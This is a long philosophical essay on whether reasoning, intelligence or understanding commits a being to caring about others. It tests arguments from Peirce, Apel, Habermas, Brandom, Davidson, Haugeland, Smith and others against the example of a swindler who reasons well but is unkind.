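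The 2008 English edition of Axel Honneth's *Reification* includes replies by Judith Butler, Raymond Geuss and Jonathan Lear. Butler and Geuss objected that involvement with others needn't be kind. People can be deeply involved with someone they hate, and an infant's attachment includes a good deal of rage. Lear doubted that the attachment a child needs to develop at all is enough to make a decent adult. Honneth accepted much of this. He answered that the recognition he had in mind was more basic than any moral attitude, and that hatred presupposes it as much as love does, because hating someone still involves seeing them as a person.

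This makes Honneth's thesis easier to believe but leaves it with much less ethical content. The swindler easily passes Honneth's test. He chose the widow because she was lonely, and a thing cannot be lonely, so he has never forgotten that she is a person.

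## Does reasoning itself commit us to obligations to others?

Levinas thought that reason begins when another person calls on us to justify ourselves, but someone who has never felt this call could disagree. Other philosophers have looked for an argument that would work even on a selfish person. They start from something he already does, such as weighing a risk or defending an opinion, and try to show that it commits him to obligations to others that he can't reject without contradicting himself.

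### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), imagined a man who has to draw a card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other has 25 black cards and 1 red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery, and he will never draw again. Peirce agreed that it would be folly to choose the mostly black pack, but he found it surprisingly hard to say why.

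The difficulty comes from Peirce's account of probability. He thought a probability was the proportion of inferences of a certain kind that turn out to be true. A man who chooses the mostly red pack has a 25/26 chance of a red card. For Peirce this means that if people kept drawing from such packs, they would get a red card about 25 times in every 26. But this man draws only once, his card will be either red or black, and no fact about his one draw corresponds to the fraction. If the card is black, he can tell himself that he acted reasonably, but that won't console him. If it's red, Peirce thought he would have to regard it as a happy accident.

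Peirce thought this problem affects ordinary life as well as strange cases like this one. We take many risks, but only a finite number before we die, so the results may not match the odds. Living for ever wouldn't solve the problem. Peirce considered a gambler who doubles his stake after each loss. If he loses $1, $2 and $4 and then wins $8, he is $1 ahead. But if he starts with $1,000, nine losses in a row cost him $511, and he can't afford the next stake of $512. If he plays for long enough, such a run is certain to happen. Peirce said that insurance companies must eventually be ruined in the same way.

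Peirce's solution was to count other people's results as well. A community that never ends takes an unlimited number of risks, so in the long run its results will match the odds. If the man cares how the whole community fares, he has a reason to follow the odds. The community can't be just his family, his country or even the human species, because any limit might make the number of risks finite again. Peirce included every kind of being with whom we could ever exchange thoughts. He concluded that "logic is rooted in the social principle", and that anyone who wouldn't sacrifice his own soul to save the whole world is illogical in all his inferences taken together.

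This comes close to the necessity claim, at least for reasoning about risks, but Peirce immediately softened it. He said that we don't have to be heroes ourselves, as long as we recognise that a hero's inferences are logical and treat our own as valid only so far as a hero would accept them. The swindler can do that by choosing whichever pack a hero would choose. Peirce's standard for unselfishness was also so low that a man could meet it without ever being kind to anyone. He said that a miser isn't selfish, because his money does him no good and he cares what happens to it after his death.

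### Why follow the odds just once?

Many philosophers would reply that the odds are relevant to the man's own card. Some think a probability can be a tendency in the situation itself, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. On this view, the mostly red pack has a strong tendency to produce a red card on this draw, even if nobody ever draws from it again. Others follow the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and treat probability as a degree of confidence. The man knows what is in each pack, so he should be much more confident of getting a red card from the mostly red one. Since he wants a red card, he has a reason to choose that pack on either view, without needing to think about anyone else.

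Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, doesn't think answers like these get rid of Peirce's question. We can still ask why the man should expect what is probable. Saying that it's likely to happen, or that it's reasonable to expect it, only repeats the advice. We can't appeal to his success over many attempts either, because he has only one. Putnam adds that if long-run success were our only reason to be reasonable, we would have less and less reason to be so as we approached death.

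Putnam finds Peirce's own solution incredible too. He says that if he were facing everlasting misery, he would choose the better pack first and foremost to avoid that misery himself. It's also unclear how caring about others would help. Suppose a million strangers draw from their own packs. The man's choice has no effect on their cards, so wanting them to be happy gives him a reason to advise them well, but not obviously a reason to choose one pack over the other for himself.

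Putnam concludes that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from self-interest or concern for others. He thinks our explanations run out here, at least for now, and borrows Wittgenstein's image of a spade hitting bedrock. He thinks ethics is in the same position. He is confident that a person with a sense of human brotherhood is better than someone without one, and that we should follow the odds even in a choice we face only once, but he can't say how he knows either.

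This is a good reply to anyone who thinks practical reasoning has a foundation that ethics lacks. But it doesn't connect the two obligations, so the swindler can accept the one about odds and reject the one about brotherhood. If Putnam is right, Peirce's card example doesn't support any of the four claims.

### Apel's self-contradictions

According to Putnam, Peirce's solution helped inspire the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who were interested in how people argue with one another. Apel holds that anyone who argues has already accepted that others may speak and object, and that nobody may coerce them, so a person who argues against this contradicts himself.

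Apel gives some examples in a chapter of Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). The simplest is a man who asserts that he doesn't exist. The idea of his not existing isn't contradictory, and one day other people will be able to say truly that he doesn't exist, but he has to exist to say it himself. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines this kind of contradiction as an inconsistency between what someone claims and something he must presuppose for his claim to be a valid act of claiming. Apel thinks a man also contradicts himself in this way if he asserts that he needn't recognise everyone who could take part in the argument as having equal rights.

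Suppose a professor tells a student that students have no right to question what professors say. He contradicts himself as follows:

1. He presents his remark as true, so he isn't just giving an order or describing his feelings.
2. By presenting it to her as true, he implies that there are reasons for her to believe it as well.
3. She asks what they are.
4. If he answers, he treats her as entitled to question him, which is exactly what he denied.
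5. If he tells her to be quiet, he has stopped arguing and started giving orders.

He therefore can't defend his claim to her without granting her the right he says she lacks. Her being a student makes no difference, because an objection is equally good or bad whoever raises it. He can't threaten her either. If she agrees only because he might fail her, her agreement is no evidence that he is right.

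Apel thinks that this gives ethics a final justification, which many philosophers consider impossible. If we try to prove a first principle, we seem able only to keep giving reasons for our reasons without end, assume what we wanted to prove, or stop at something we haven't proved. Apel agrees that we can't prove the rules of argument without assuming them. But he regards this as a sign that they are unavoidable, since even a sceptic who argues against them has to rely on them.

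However, a statement can be true even if nobody can assert it without contradicting himself. I am often silent, but I can't truthfully say aloud, "I am silent." Perhaps students have no right to question professors, even though the professor can't consistently argue this with them. Habermas is more cautious than Apel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he uses such contradictions to identify the rules of argument but doesn't think they justify the rules.

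### From rules of discussion to a moral principle

Habermas borrows a sample of these rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. They are roughly as follows:

- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, make any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

Few real discussions meet this standard. But if we learn that the chairman of an inquiry threatened some witnesses, we trust its conclusions less, which suggests we were assuming something like the third rule.

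Habermas hoped to derive a moral principle from these rules, together with an idea of what it means to justify a norm. Under this principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the likely consequences for everyone's interests if people generally followed it. A norm that let lenders seize a house after one missed payment might suit lenders, but it would be valid only if borrowers could accept it too. Kant thought each of us could test a rule alone by asking whether we could will it as a universal law, whereas Habermas wants the people affected to discuss it together.

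The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that hardly anyone, even among Habermas's followers, thinks the derivation works. Habermas kept adding stronger premises and later offered the principle as a hypothesis. Seyla Benhabib proposed adding two moral premises, universal respect and equal reciprocity. These would give the argument more ethical content, but the swindler could reject both without contradicting himself.

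The rules give the borrower a right to say that she would be homeless, but they don't give the lenders a reason to care. The lenders could let her speak for as long as she liked, agree that everything she said was true, and take the house anyway.

The rules also cover only those who can speak. Neither a newborn baby nor a calf can question an assertion. Habermas allows participants to put themselves in the place of people who are absent, including those not yet born, so somebody could speak for the baby. But the baby isn't a partner in the discussion, so the obligation to speak for it must come from something other than these rules.

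### Brandom on commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom would say that we can't escape the rules of discussion by keeping our opinions to ourselves, because even a private belief depends on other people. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares a person who says "that's red" with a parrot that has learned to make the same noise whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but Brandom concludes that it isn't claiming anything, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

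Brandom thinks that to believe or assert something is to take on a commitment. If a woman says that the last bus leaves at noon, she is also committed to there being no bus at one. If others challenge her, she has to show them the timetable or take back what she said. If they believe her and miss a one o'clock bus, they can hold her responsible. Brandom compares this to a game in which all the players keep score by tracking what each person is committed to and entitled to say.

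If Brandom is right, nobody could have beliefs without belonging to a practice in which people hold one another to what they say. This supports the weaker reading of the necessity claim, which requires only answerability, but only for creatures that give and ask for reasons. Brandom distinguishes these creatures from animals that merely perceive and respond to things, so a crow that drops stones into a tube of water may still be intelligent without being answerable to anyone.

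This kind of answerability also doesn't make anyone kind. A swindler tracks commitments very well. He knows exactly what a widow thinks he has promised her, and he leaves town before she can hold him to it. When he plans a fraud with an accomplice, they may challenge each other's assumptions more carefully than many honest people do. He can know that he is answerable to the widow without wanting to repay her.

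### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, asked what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. Suppose a child says "cow" whenever she sees a cow. Light from the cow reaches her eye, which sends signals to her brain, so she is responding to the light and the signals as well as to the cow. Davidson thought that if we looked only at the child, nothing would determine which of these her word was about.

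Now suppose her father is also looking at the cow. Each responds to the cow and to the other. The light and the signals are different for each of them, but the two chains of causes meet at the cow. Davidson called this triangulation. It also helps to explain how the child gets the idea of being wrong. If she says "cow" when they are looking at a horse, her father doesn't react as she expects, and she can begin to distinguish how things are from how they seem to her. Davidson thought nobody could have beliefs without the idea of being wrong, and that having this idea requires language. So in his view we need other people to have theories at all, and not only to criticise them as Popper wanted.

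Critics have doubted that a second person is necessary. A child alone in a field could walk round the cow and see it from several sides, and the light reaching her would come from the same place each time. She might also learn she had made a mistake when the cow she expected to milk turned out to be a bull. Davidson could reply that she would be surprised but might not yet have the idea of a false belief.

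Even if Davidson is right, the other person needn't be kind. Two burglars who watch the same guard and each other also form a triangle. Davidson's argument mostly supports the origin claim, because he thinks a history of such contact gives our words and thoughts their content. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of him, and he denied that the copy would have any thoughts, since it had never learned what any word meant. The swindler does have such a history. His parents may have taught him to speak with great patience, but he can still use the words he learned from them to cheat people.

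Some philosophers hope to find more ethical content in our dependence on others. In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) mentions his related argument that being an agent depends on social conditions. He argues that these conditions commit agents to negotiating about what agency is, but not to any particular behaviour. He thinks this negotiation is the lawmaking Kant described in an ideal community, where persons treat one another as ends. That would make it ethical, but people often negotiate with those they can threaten. Walden would have to show that this doesn't count as negotiating in his sense.

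### Honest with some, ruthless with the rest

Apel realises that people can cooperate for bad purposes. In his chapter in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he considers criminals who agree on how to run a drug trade without disturbance. He says this is only bargaining. Each side agrees because it expects to gain, and may break the agreement when it would gain more by doing so. Neither considers the people it harms. In an argument about what is right, they would have to consider everyone's interests.

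But besides bargaining, the two gangs may need to find out which harbour the police watch at night. The youngest member may have seen a patrol boat, and a leader who beats people for bringing bad news will soon stop hearing any. So the gangs have good reason to let everyone speak, welcome objections and avoid threats. They can follow all of Habermas's rules among themselves until they have the answer, and then sell drugs to schoolchildren. If they overheard a police officer say something relevant, they would take that into account too, but they wouldn't have to include her in the discussion.

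The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer explained why this is possible in *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986). He argued that obligations of rationality concern arguments, no matter who makes them, whereas we have moral obligations to people regardless of their arguments. If a cleaner notices a mistake in a scientist's experiment, the scientist is irrational if she ignores him because he is a cleaner. If he has nothing to say about the experiment, the rules of rationality give her no reason to take notice of him, but it would still be wrong for her to steal his coat. Wellmer also pointed out that a duty not to suppress arguments doesn't tell us whom we have to argue with, or about what, so the swindler can consider every argument he hears without ever asking the widow whether he may take her savings.

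Similarly, Velasco (2020), in *O debate Habermas versus Apel sobre a ética do discurso*, finds that the debate between Apel and Habermas mixes up questions about what arguing presupposes with questions about moral obligation.

Apel replies that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted that argument is the only way to justify a disputed claim, including a claim about how people should behave outside the discussion. If the swindler says he was entitled to the widow's savings and she denies it, he can't show that he is right without answering her. This is a good reply to a swindler who claims to be in the right, but he may make no such claim. If he never asks what he owes her, he hasn't agreed to let an argument settle it.

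Wellmer's distinction is also less sharp in practice, because we can't consider an argument that somebody is too frightened to put forward. Suppose a council wants to know how a new road would affect a village. The villagers know things that the council doesn't, but they won't mention them if they fear losing their homes in retaliation, so an honest inquiry would have to protect them. This gives some support to the excellence claim, because people who frighten others will often be worse informed. But once the council has learned what it wants to know, the rules of inquiry don't stop it from building the road through the village.

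### What if someone refuses to argue?

The swindler could also stop arguing altogether. Habermas considers this in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). He accepts that a sceptic can refuse to discuss morality, but says the sceptic can't withdraw for long from everyday life, where people make claims and expect one another to support them. A sceptic who tried would risk mental illness or suicide. The swindler talks to people all day, so he hasn't withdrawn. Habermas would say that his lies depend on honest communication, since they work only if the widow thinks he is sincere.

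Habermas argued that using language to manipulate people always depends on using it to reach an understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this, although Joseph Heath has offered another argument for it. The swindler's lies probably do depend on people using language to reach an understanding. But we can depend on a practice without committing ourselves to it. A forger needs other people to use real banknotes, and he has good reason to hope they won't start forging too. They can rightly blame him for exploiting their honesty, but he isn't contradicting himself.

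Habermas (1998) also accepts that moral knowledge has become detached from moral motivation now that moral practice is no longer tied to a hope of salvation. The swindler might take part in a fair discussion, agree that fraud is wrong, and still continue to defraud people.

### Enoch's shmagent

Even if the swindler can't avoid the rules, we can ask why he should care about them. David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, put this question to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who try to derive norms from what it is to act. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that whenever we act we are trying to make ourselves into unified agents, and that we can't fully succeed unless we are moral. Enoch imagines somebody who is content to be a "shmagent" instead, doing things very like actions but without the aim Korsgaard describes.

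Suppose a man moves chess pieces correctly but doesn't try to checkmate his opponent, because he likes making patterns on the board. We can tell him that he isn't really playing chess. He can answer that he is playing "shmess", and that we haven't given him any reason to play chess instead. Similarly, if being moral is part of being an agent, as trying to checkmate is part of playing chess, we seem to need a reason to be agents before we have a reason to be moral.

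Defenders of Korsgaard and Velleman often reply that we can give up chess but not agency. Asking whether we should be agents means looking for reasons, which is something agents do. Enoch thinks this isn't enough. Suppose a prisoner's guards make him play chess every day. He can't leave the game, but he may still have no reason to try to win.

Two other replies are more promising. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection because they misunderstood where the norm of agency gets its authority. On this account, the question of what reasons we have makes sense only from an agent's point of view, so the shmagent has no further question to ask. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that being an agent could give us reasons even if we had no reason to be agents. Parenthood seems to work this way. A man may have had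 no good reason to become a father, but now that he has a daughter, he has a reason to feed her.

The comparison with parenthood suggests that Enoch's objection isn't decisive. But the father's reason comes from his daughter's needs, and it's much less obvious that arguing gives the swindler a comparable reason to look after the widow.

*Habermasian Constructivism* (2020) accepts that Korsgaard's strategy is vulnerable to Enoch and offers Habermas's theory as an alternative. It describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to construct morality through a procedure. If the rules of the procedure are moral, we have assumed some of what we wanted to construct. If they aren't, we have to explain how the procedure can produce moral obligations. Habermas faces the second problem, since he denies that any substantive moral norm follows directly from the rules of discussion.

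It's also easier to stop arguing than to stop being an agent. If the swindler asks Apel why he should follow the rules of argument, Apel can point out that the swindler is already arguing. The swindler can admit this, give honest reasons until the conversation ends, and then swindle the widow.

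## Must an intelligent being care, and must it care about others?

The rules of discussion may oblige the swindler to answer the widow, but they can't make him care what happens to her. Some writers start from caring instead, and hold that nobody understands anything unless some things matter to them. Others add that a being becomes more intelligent as it takes on other beings' troubles. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a man can care deeply about his stamp collection without caring about other people.

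### Haugeland's story of the rat

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, notes that Haugeland was drawing on Heidegger, who thought care was the basic character of human life.

Haugeland asked what a computer would need in order to understand English. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on his paper, describes the difficulties. One is that understanding English takes common sense. If a woman says she left her raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet, we know that "it" means the raincoat, but grammar alone doesn't tell us so. The deepest difficulty concerns the self. Haugeland illustrated it with a story about a friend whose tame white rat used to follow her around a campus.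 One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

German has several words for "sheepish". Some suggest that a person is simple or stupid, others that she is bashful. To choose correctly, a translator has to recognize when the person is embarrassed. Haugeland thought that a being could understand embarrassment only if it had a sense of itself that mattered to it and that events could damage. He also doubted that engineers could leave such cases until later, because everyday talk may be as full of them as literature is.

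This now looks wrong as a prediction about translation, since language models translate stories like this one and would very probably choose a word for "bashful". Haugeland's supporters can reply that a model may find the right word without understanding it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) holds that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and rejects "additive" theories in favour of "transformative" ones. Roughly, an additive theory treats care as one more ability, so a machine without it could still understand most of the rat story. On a transformative theory, care changes the nature of all the other abilities, so the machine wouldn't understand the story at all.

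The reply weakens Haugeland's example, which was persuasive because a translator who didn't care seemed bound to make mistakes. If such a translator makes none, Haugeland's supporters have to say what it lacks without pointing to a mistake.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Toronto, dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to Haugeland. He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which he defined as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recalls in her tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, that he spoke of a "dispassionate passion".

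*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Drossbucket, 2022) quotes one of Smith's examples. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its slot. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the user's stick from whatever happens to be in the slot.

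An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could copy the number too. A woman also won't notice if somebody swaps her wedding ring for a perfect copy, but when she finds out, she will want her own ring back. Smith thought that to take an object as an object, a system has to distinguish appearance from reality, the difference has to matter to it, and it has to correct its picture of the world when that picture is wrong. He wrote that nothing matters to most of the computer systems we build. Margaret Boden, another philosopher of AI, said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less".

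The swindler easily meets this part of Smith's standard. He cares whether a banknote is genuine and whether the widow has savings, and he changes his plan when he finds he is wrong about her. But he lacks the ethical commitment. Smith also said that people lack judgment when they fail "to uphold the highest principles of justice and humanity", and he compared judgment to practical wisdom, which for Aristotle requires good aims.

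Smith needs a further argument to get from respect for the facts to respect for justice. In a review that the blog enowning (2020) quotes, Maya Krishnan notes that he adds ethical content to Heidegger's ideas, and that the origin of this content in Heidegger's work isn't obvious. The swindler knows what the widow has at stake, and a good forger respects the facts about paper and ink more than most honest people do. So it wouldn't be enough for Smith to say that anyone who sees the world as it is will see that other people have as much at stake as they do.

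Smith's claim is more convincing when he limits it to ethics. In a talk abstract, Smith (2017) said that ethical deliberation requires judgment, whereas ethical consequences don't. A faulty brake can kill someone without making any judgment. But a person deliberating about what she owes her brother has to care about the answer at least a little, or she isn't really deliberating. This shows that ethical thinking requires caring, but not that a geometer needs to care.

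Smith's *Reckoning and Judgment* supports different claims in different places. He calls reckoning and judgment two kinds of intelligence, which fits the excellence claim. But he also denies that any current or proposed approach to AI will lead to "genuine intelligence", which sounds more like the necessity claim. He calls judgment a standard to which human thinking should aspire, so he must think people often fall short of it. If they still count as intelligent when they fall short, the excellence claim is the better reading.

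### Is competence enough?

Supporters of the performance view can say that it makes no difference whether anything matters to a system, as long as it does its job. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give this view to a character called Alfred. Alfred wants a self-driving car to change course when its detector beeps, and doesn't care whether it knows that there is a pedestrian in the road. He says the same about human drivers. The philosopher talking to him partly agrees, but thinks we gain something by describing people as having thoughts about the world. If we do, we have some reason to try describing AI systems that way too.

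Alfred is right that the pedestrian is equally safe either way, provided the detector beeps. Cases the designers never thought of are harder, such as two men carrying a wardrobe across the road so that only their legs show. A driver who cares about not killing anyone will brake even if she has never seen anything like it. This suggests that care helps people deal with the unexpected. But Alfred can answer that a car with broader training would brake too, and engineers can test whether it does. If the car handles strange situations as well as the driver does, care is only one way to be competent.

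The same problem arises for an argument about hallucination, in which language models state things that aren't true. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), which also draws on Heidegger, argues that hallucination is structural, because the models produce language without any grounding in a world where things matter. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's tribute complained that AI tools invent court cases. A lawyer who cares about her client will check that a case exists, but an indifferent program that looks up every case before citing it would also catch the invented ones. The same comment mentions lawyers who don't bother to check.

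Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it has no agreed definition, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, think language models appear to have some understanding of language. If we apply Chalmers's test and stop using the word, two questions remain: whether anything is at stake for the system, and whether this affects what it can do. Haugeland and Smith have a good case that nothing was at stake for the computers they knew, but the evidence from translation is against Haugeland on the second question.

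There is also reason to be wary of definitions that exclude whatever machines have just learned to do. In the eighteenth century, people admired great feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but once machines could calculate, many dismissed calculation as mindless. Smith's low opinion of reckoning could be another example. Or people may have been wrong to be so impressed by arithmetic.

Even if understanding requires care, that care needn't be for others. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests that we might eventually make computers give a damn by making them respond to limits such as finite time. A machine that worried about running out of time would care about something, but perhaps only about itself.

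### Stress, care and the cognitive light cone

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) argues that caring about others increases intelligence. It aims to compare bacteria, people and machines on one scale.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stress | The gap between the current state and the best one |
| Care | Concern to relieve stress |
| Intelligence | The degree of a being's capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it |
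| Cognitive light cone | The boundary, in space and time, of the largest goals a being can pursue |

A being's cognitive light cone is the range of things it can care about. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks the events that can affect a given event or be affected by it. A bacterium's cognitive light cone extends to the sugar around it. A dog's is larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. People can care about what will happen after they die. Doctor and colleagues draw a separate cone for the states a being can physically reach, because we can care about things beyond our reach, as a prisoner can care about a daughter he will never see again.

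Care in this sense is much simpler than what Haugeland had in mind. It requires only that a system work towards a goal and correct for disturbances, without any self-awareness. Doctor and colleagues compare stress with the number that a machine-learning program is trained to reduce, so on their definition computers already care about something. This makes it difficult to combine their argument with Haugeland's, because their definition implies that he was wrong about computers, and on his we can't assume that bacteria care about anything.

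Their main biological example is cooperation between cells. Some cells are connected by channels called gap junctions, which let signals pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of another. If an injury causes calcium to rise in one cell and spread to its neighbours, they can't tell whose injury it was, so they respond as if it were their own. Cells joined this way can build an organ, a goal no single cell could pursue. Doctor and colleagues say the self has grown, without the cells becoming any less selfish. In cancer this reverses, and cells treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

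The example shows that sharing signals lets a group pursue larger goals, but not that those goals are ethical. A tiger's cells cooperate just as well while the tiger is killing a deer.

### Forty thermostat readings

Doctor and colleagues claim that taking on others' stress as a primary goal "necessarily increases the cognitive boundary of an individual" and raises its intelligence. A small example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a woman keeps her flat at the temperature she likes for ten hours and checks it once an hour. She has one state to regulate at ten times, which gives her 10 targets. If she also looks after three neighbours' flats, she has 4 × 10 = 40 targets. We can add up her stress as follows:

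Stress = Σ |x(i, t) − g(i, t)|, added up over every flat i and every hour t

Here x is the actual temperature of a flat and g is the temperature she is aiming for. Suppose at noon her flat is 1 degree too cold, and her neighbours' flats are 2, 0 and 3 degrees too cold. If she cares only about her own flat, her stress for that hour is 1. If she cares about all four, it is 1 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 6. Caring about all four gives her more to find out and do, and she will probably learn more about heating.

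However, she could have 40 targets without being kind to anybody.

| Who controls the heating | Target for each flat | Does the person need to know what the neighbours want? | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper | Her own preference at home, and each neighbour's preference in theirs | Yes | 40 |
| A landlord who wants three tenants to leave | 20 degrees at home and 5 degrees in theirs | No | 40 |
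| A torturer with three victims | His own preference at home, and whatever each victim can least bear in theirs | Yes | 40 |
| A recluse with a four-room flat | His own preference in every room | No | 40 |

The torturer needs the same knowledge as the helper and uses it to make his victims as uncomfortable as possible. The recluse has as many goals as either and never thinks about another person. Doctor and colleagues could answer that taking on someone's stress means wanting to relieve it, which rules out the torturer. But that makes him unkind by definition, without showing that his task is smaller or that he does it less well.

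Someone who takes on more targets may also meet a smaller share of them. Suppose the helper meets 9 of her 10 targets when she looks after only her own flat, but 12 of 40 when she looks after all four. She relieves more stress in total, but her success rate falls from 90 to 30 per cent. A child who wants to end all wars has a larger light cone than an engineer who wants to mend a bridge, but we wouldn't conclude that the child is more intelligent.

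This matters for the paper's main case, the bodhisattva vow. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva promises to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues say that a person who takes this vow immediately extends the range of her care from finite to infinite. They also accept that she will carry on much as before in many ways, so any larger abilities have to come later than her larger goals.

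Care may well lead to those abilities. A father whose daughter has a rare disease may learn more biology in a year than he learned at school. In that case, care is a cause of intelligence and needn't be part of it. Other motives can have the same effect. A man who hates his business rival may study accounting for years to ruin him.

### The conqueror and the devil

Doctor and colleagues consider someone who, unlike a bodhisattva, vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They argue that his light cone only seems infinite, because people's personal wishes are limited and fairly predictable, and mostly concern things like pleasure, wealth and health. But a bodhisattva has to find out what endlessly many different beings need.

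This is partly right. A conqueror who wants only tribute needs to know how much grain each village has, but not what the villagers hope for their children. But if he wants to keep what he has conquered, he has to foresee revolts, and each village may have its own reasons to rebel. A simple goal can be hard to achieve, as in chess, where people spend their lives learning how to checkmate an opponent.

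They also discuss Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who wants nothing for himself and only tries to prevent every being from awakening. Since personal wishes can't limit him, they say instead that he wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than the bodhisattva's endless transformation. This reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They trace intelligence back to homeostasis, the effort of living things to keep a state steady against disturbances, so keeping things as they are can't be easy in general. A prison governor who wants nothing to change, for example, has to anticipate every new escape plan. And a devil who wanted to invent new kinds of suffering forever would be aiming at transformation as much as any bodhisattva.

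Doctor and colleagues apply the same test to the accumulation view. They suggest that someone who vows only to know everything would have a less impressive range than a bodhisattva, because knowledge alone gives no drive to change anything and may lead to "a potentially self-defeating passivity". But people who want only to know things still change the world a good deal to find them out. Physicists, for example, have dug long tunnels to make particles collide.

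Doctor and colleagues say that goals cease to exist if the range of care shrinks to a point or spreads over every possible state. It's hard to see how this fits their praise of the bodhisattva's vow, which makes care infinite. Perhaps a bodhisattva cares about every being without being equally content with every state those beings might be in.

### Do people expect the clever to be good?

Caring and intelligence may seem naturally linked because many people already expect to find them together. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with about 3,900 participants. In one, people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as rated by experts as very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the highly intelligent man or AI to be more moral, and the highly moral man or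 AI to be more intelligent. They thought the immoral Tom was particularly unintelligent.

In another study, participants first read that Tom or the AI had low intelligence, and then that a breakthrough (a pill, in Tom's case) had raised it to a superhuman level. Participants' ratings of morality went up, more for the AI than for Tom. In later studies, Myers and Everett described intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and people still expected greater intelligence to bring a stronger motivation to be moral.

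This complicates the idea that ordinary speakers treat intelligence and goodness as separate. However, the participants were guessing about a trait that nobody had described to them. Someone who hears that a man is cruel may guess that he is stupid, then change her mind when she learns that he has fooled a whole town. The participants' expectations also don't show that intelligence and goodness are actually linked. According to the orthogonality thesis, a pill that made Tom better at reaching his goals could leave those goals unchanged.

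### Drug cartels care too

Rousse, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI research to pay more attention to care, but denies that care is good in itself. He quotes the nurses Patricia Benner and Judith Wrubel, who say caring means that "persons, events, projects, and things matter to people". Without care, nothing would stand out as more important than anything else. In this sense, he says, drug cartels care about their work as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. If Rousse is right, a drug trafficker might understand everything he needs to, even if Haugeland is correct that understanding requires care.

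Rousse thinks that care is ethical only if it also respects accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination, so that one group can't pursue what matters to it without answering to the claims of others. He adds these requirements to care and doesn't derive them from it, which is an important concession for anyone who hopes to base ethics on care.

He also argues that care isn't a feeling of affection but a set of skills, and he describes four:

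- Receptivity is the ability to be struck by something before working out what use it is.
- Linguistic articulation means putting a vague concern into words that other people can use.
- Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a project or a relationship without any guarantee.
- Conscientious coordination means making and keeping the requests and promises through which people look after what they share.

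A cartel needs at least the last two, because smugglers take risks for one another and can't move a shipment unless people keep their promises. The second gives better evidence that care can improve understanding. Rousse cites Miranda Fricker's account of how the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise widespread mistreatment at work and organise against it. The women who coined the phrase had noticed a pattern that many of their managers had missed, probably because the managers didn't care enough to look. This gives the excellence claim some support, although people who care only about their own treatment can notice such patterns too.

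If these skills need practice, people can also lose them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the word "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will hand their work to machines and forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they may also forget how to care. For example, a man who lets a program write all his letters to a grieving friend may never work out what he wants to say to her.

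### Gopnik on caregiving

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist known for her work on how children learn, argues that looking after people takes a kind of intelligence that AI researchers have neglected. As Rousse describes her view, a good caregiver supports other people's developing ability to act for themselves, rather than aiming at an outcome fixed in advance.

Suppose a father is getting his three-year-old daughter ready to go out. He could tie her shoes in twenty seconds, but he might let her try for ten minutes because he wants her to learn to manage without him, and she may one day make choices he would never have made for her. He has to judge how much to help, notice when effort is turning into despair, and adjust as she gets better at it. Brian Christian, who writes about AI and human values, adds that carers often act against what a person wants at the moment for the sake of her overall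 good. That also takes judgement, since controlling parents say they are acting for their child's good too.

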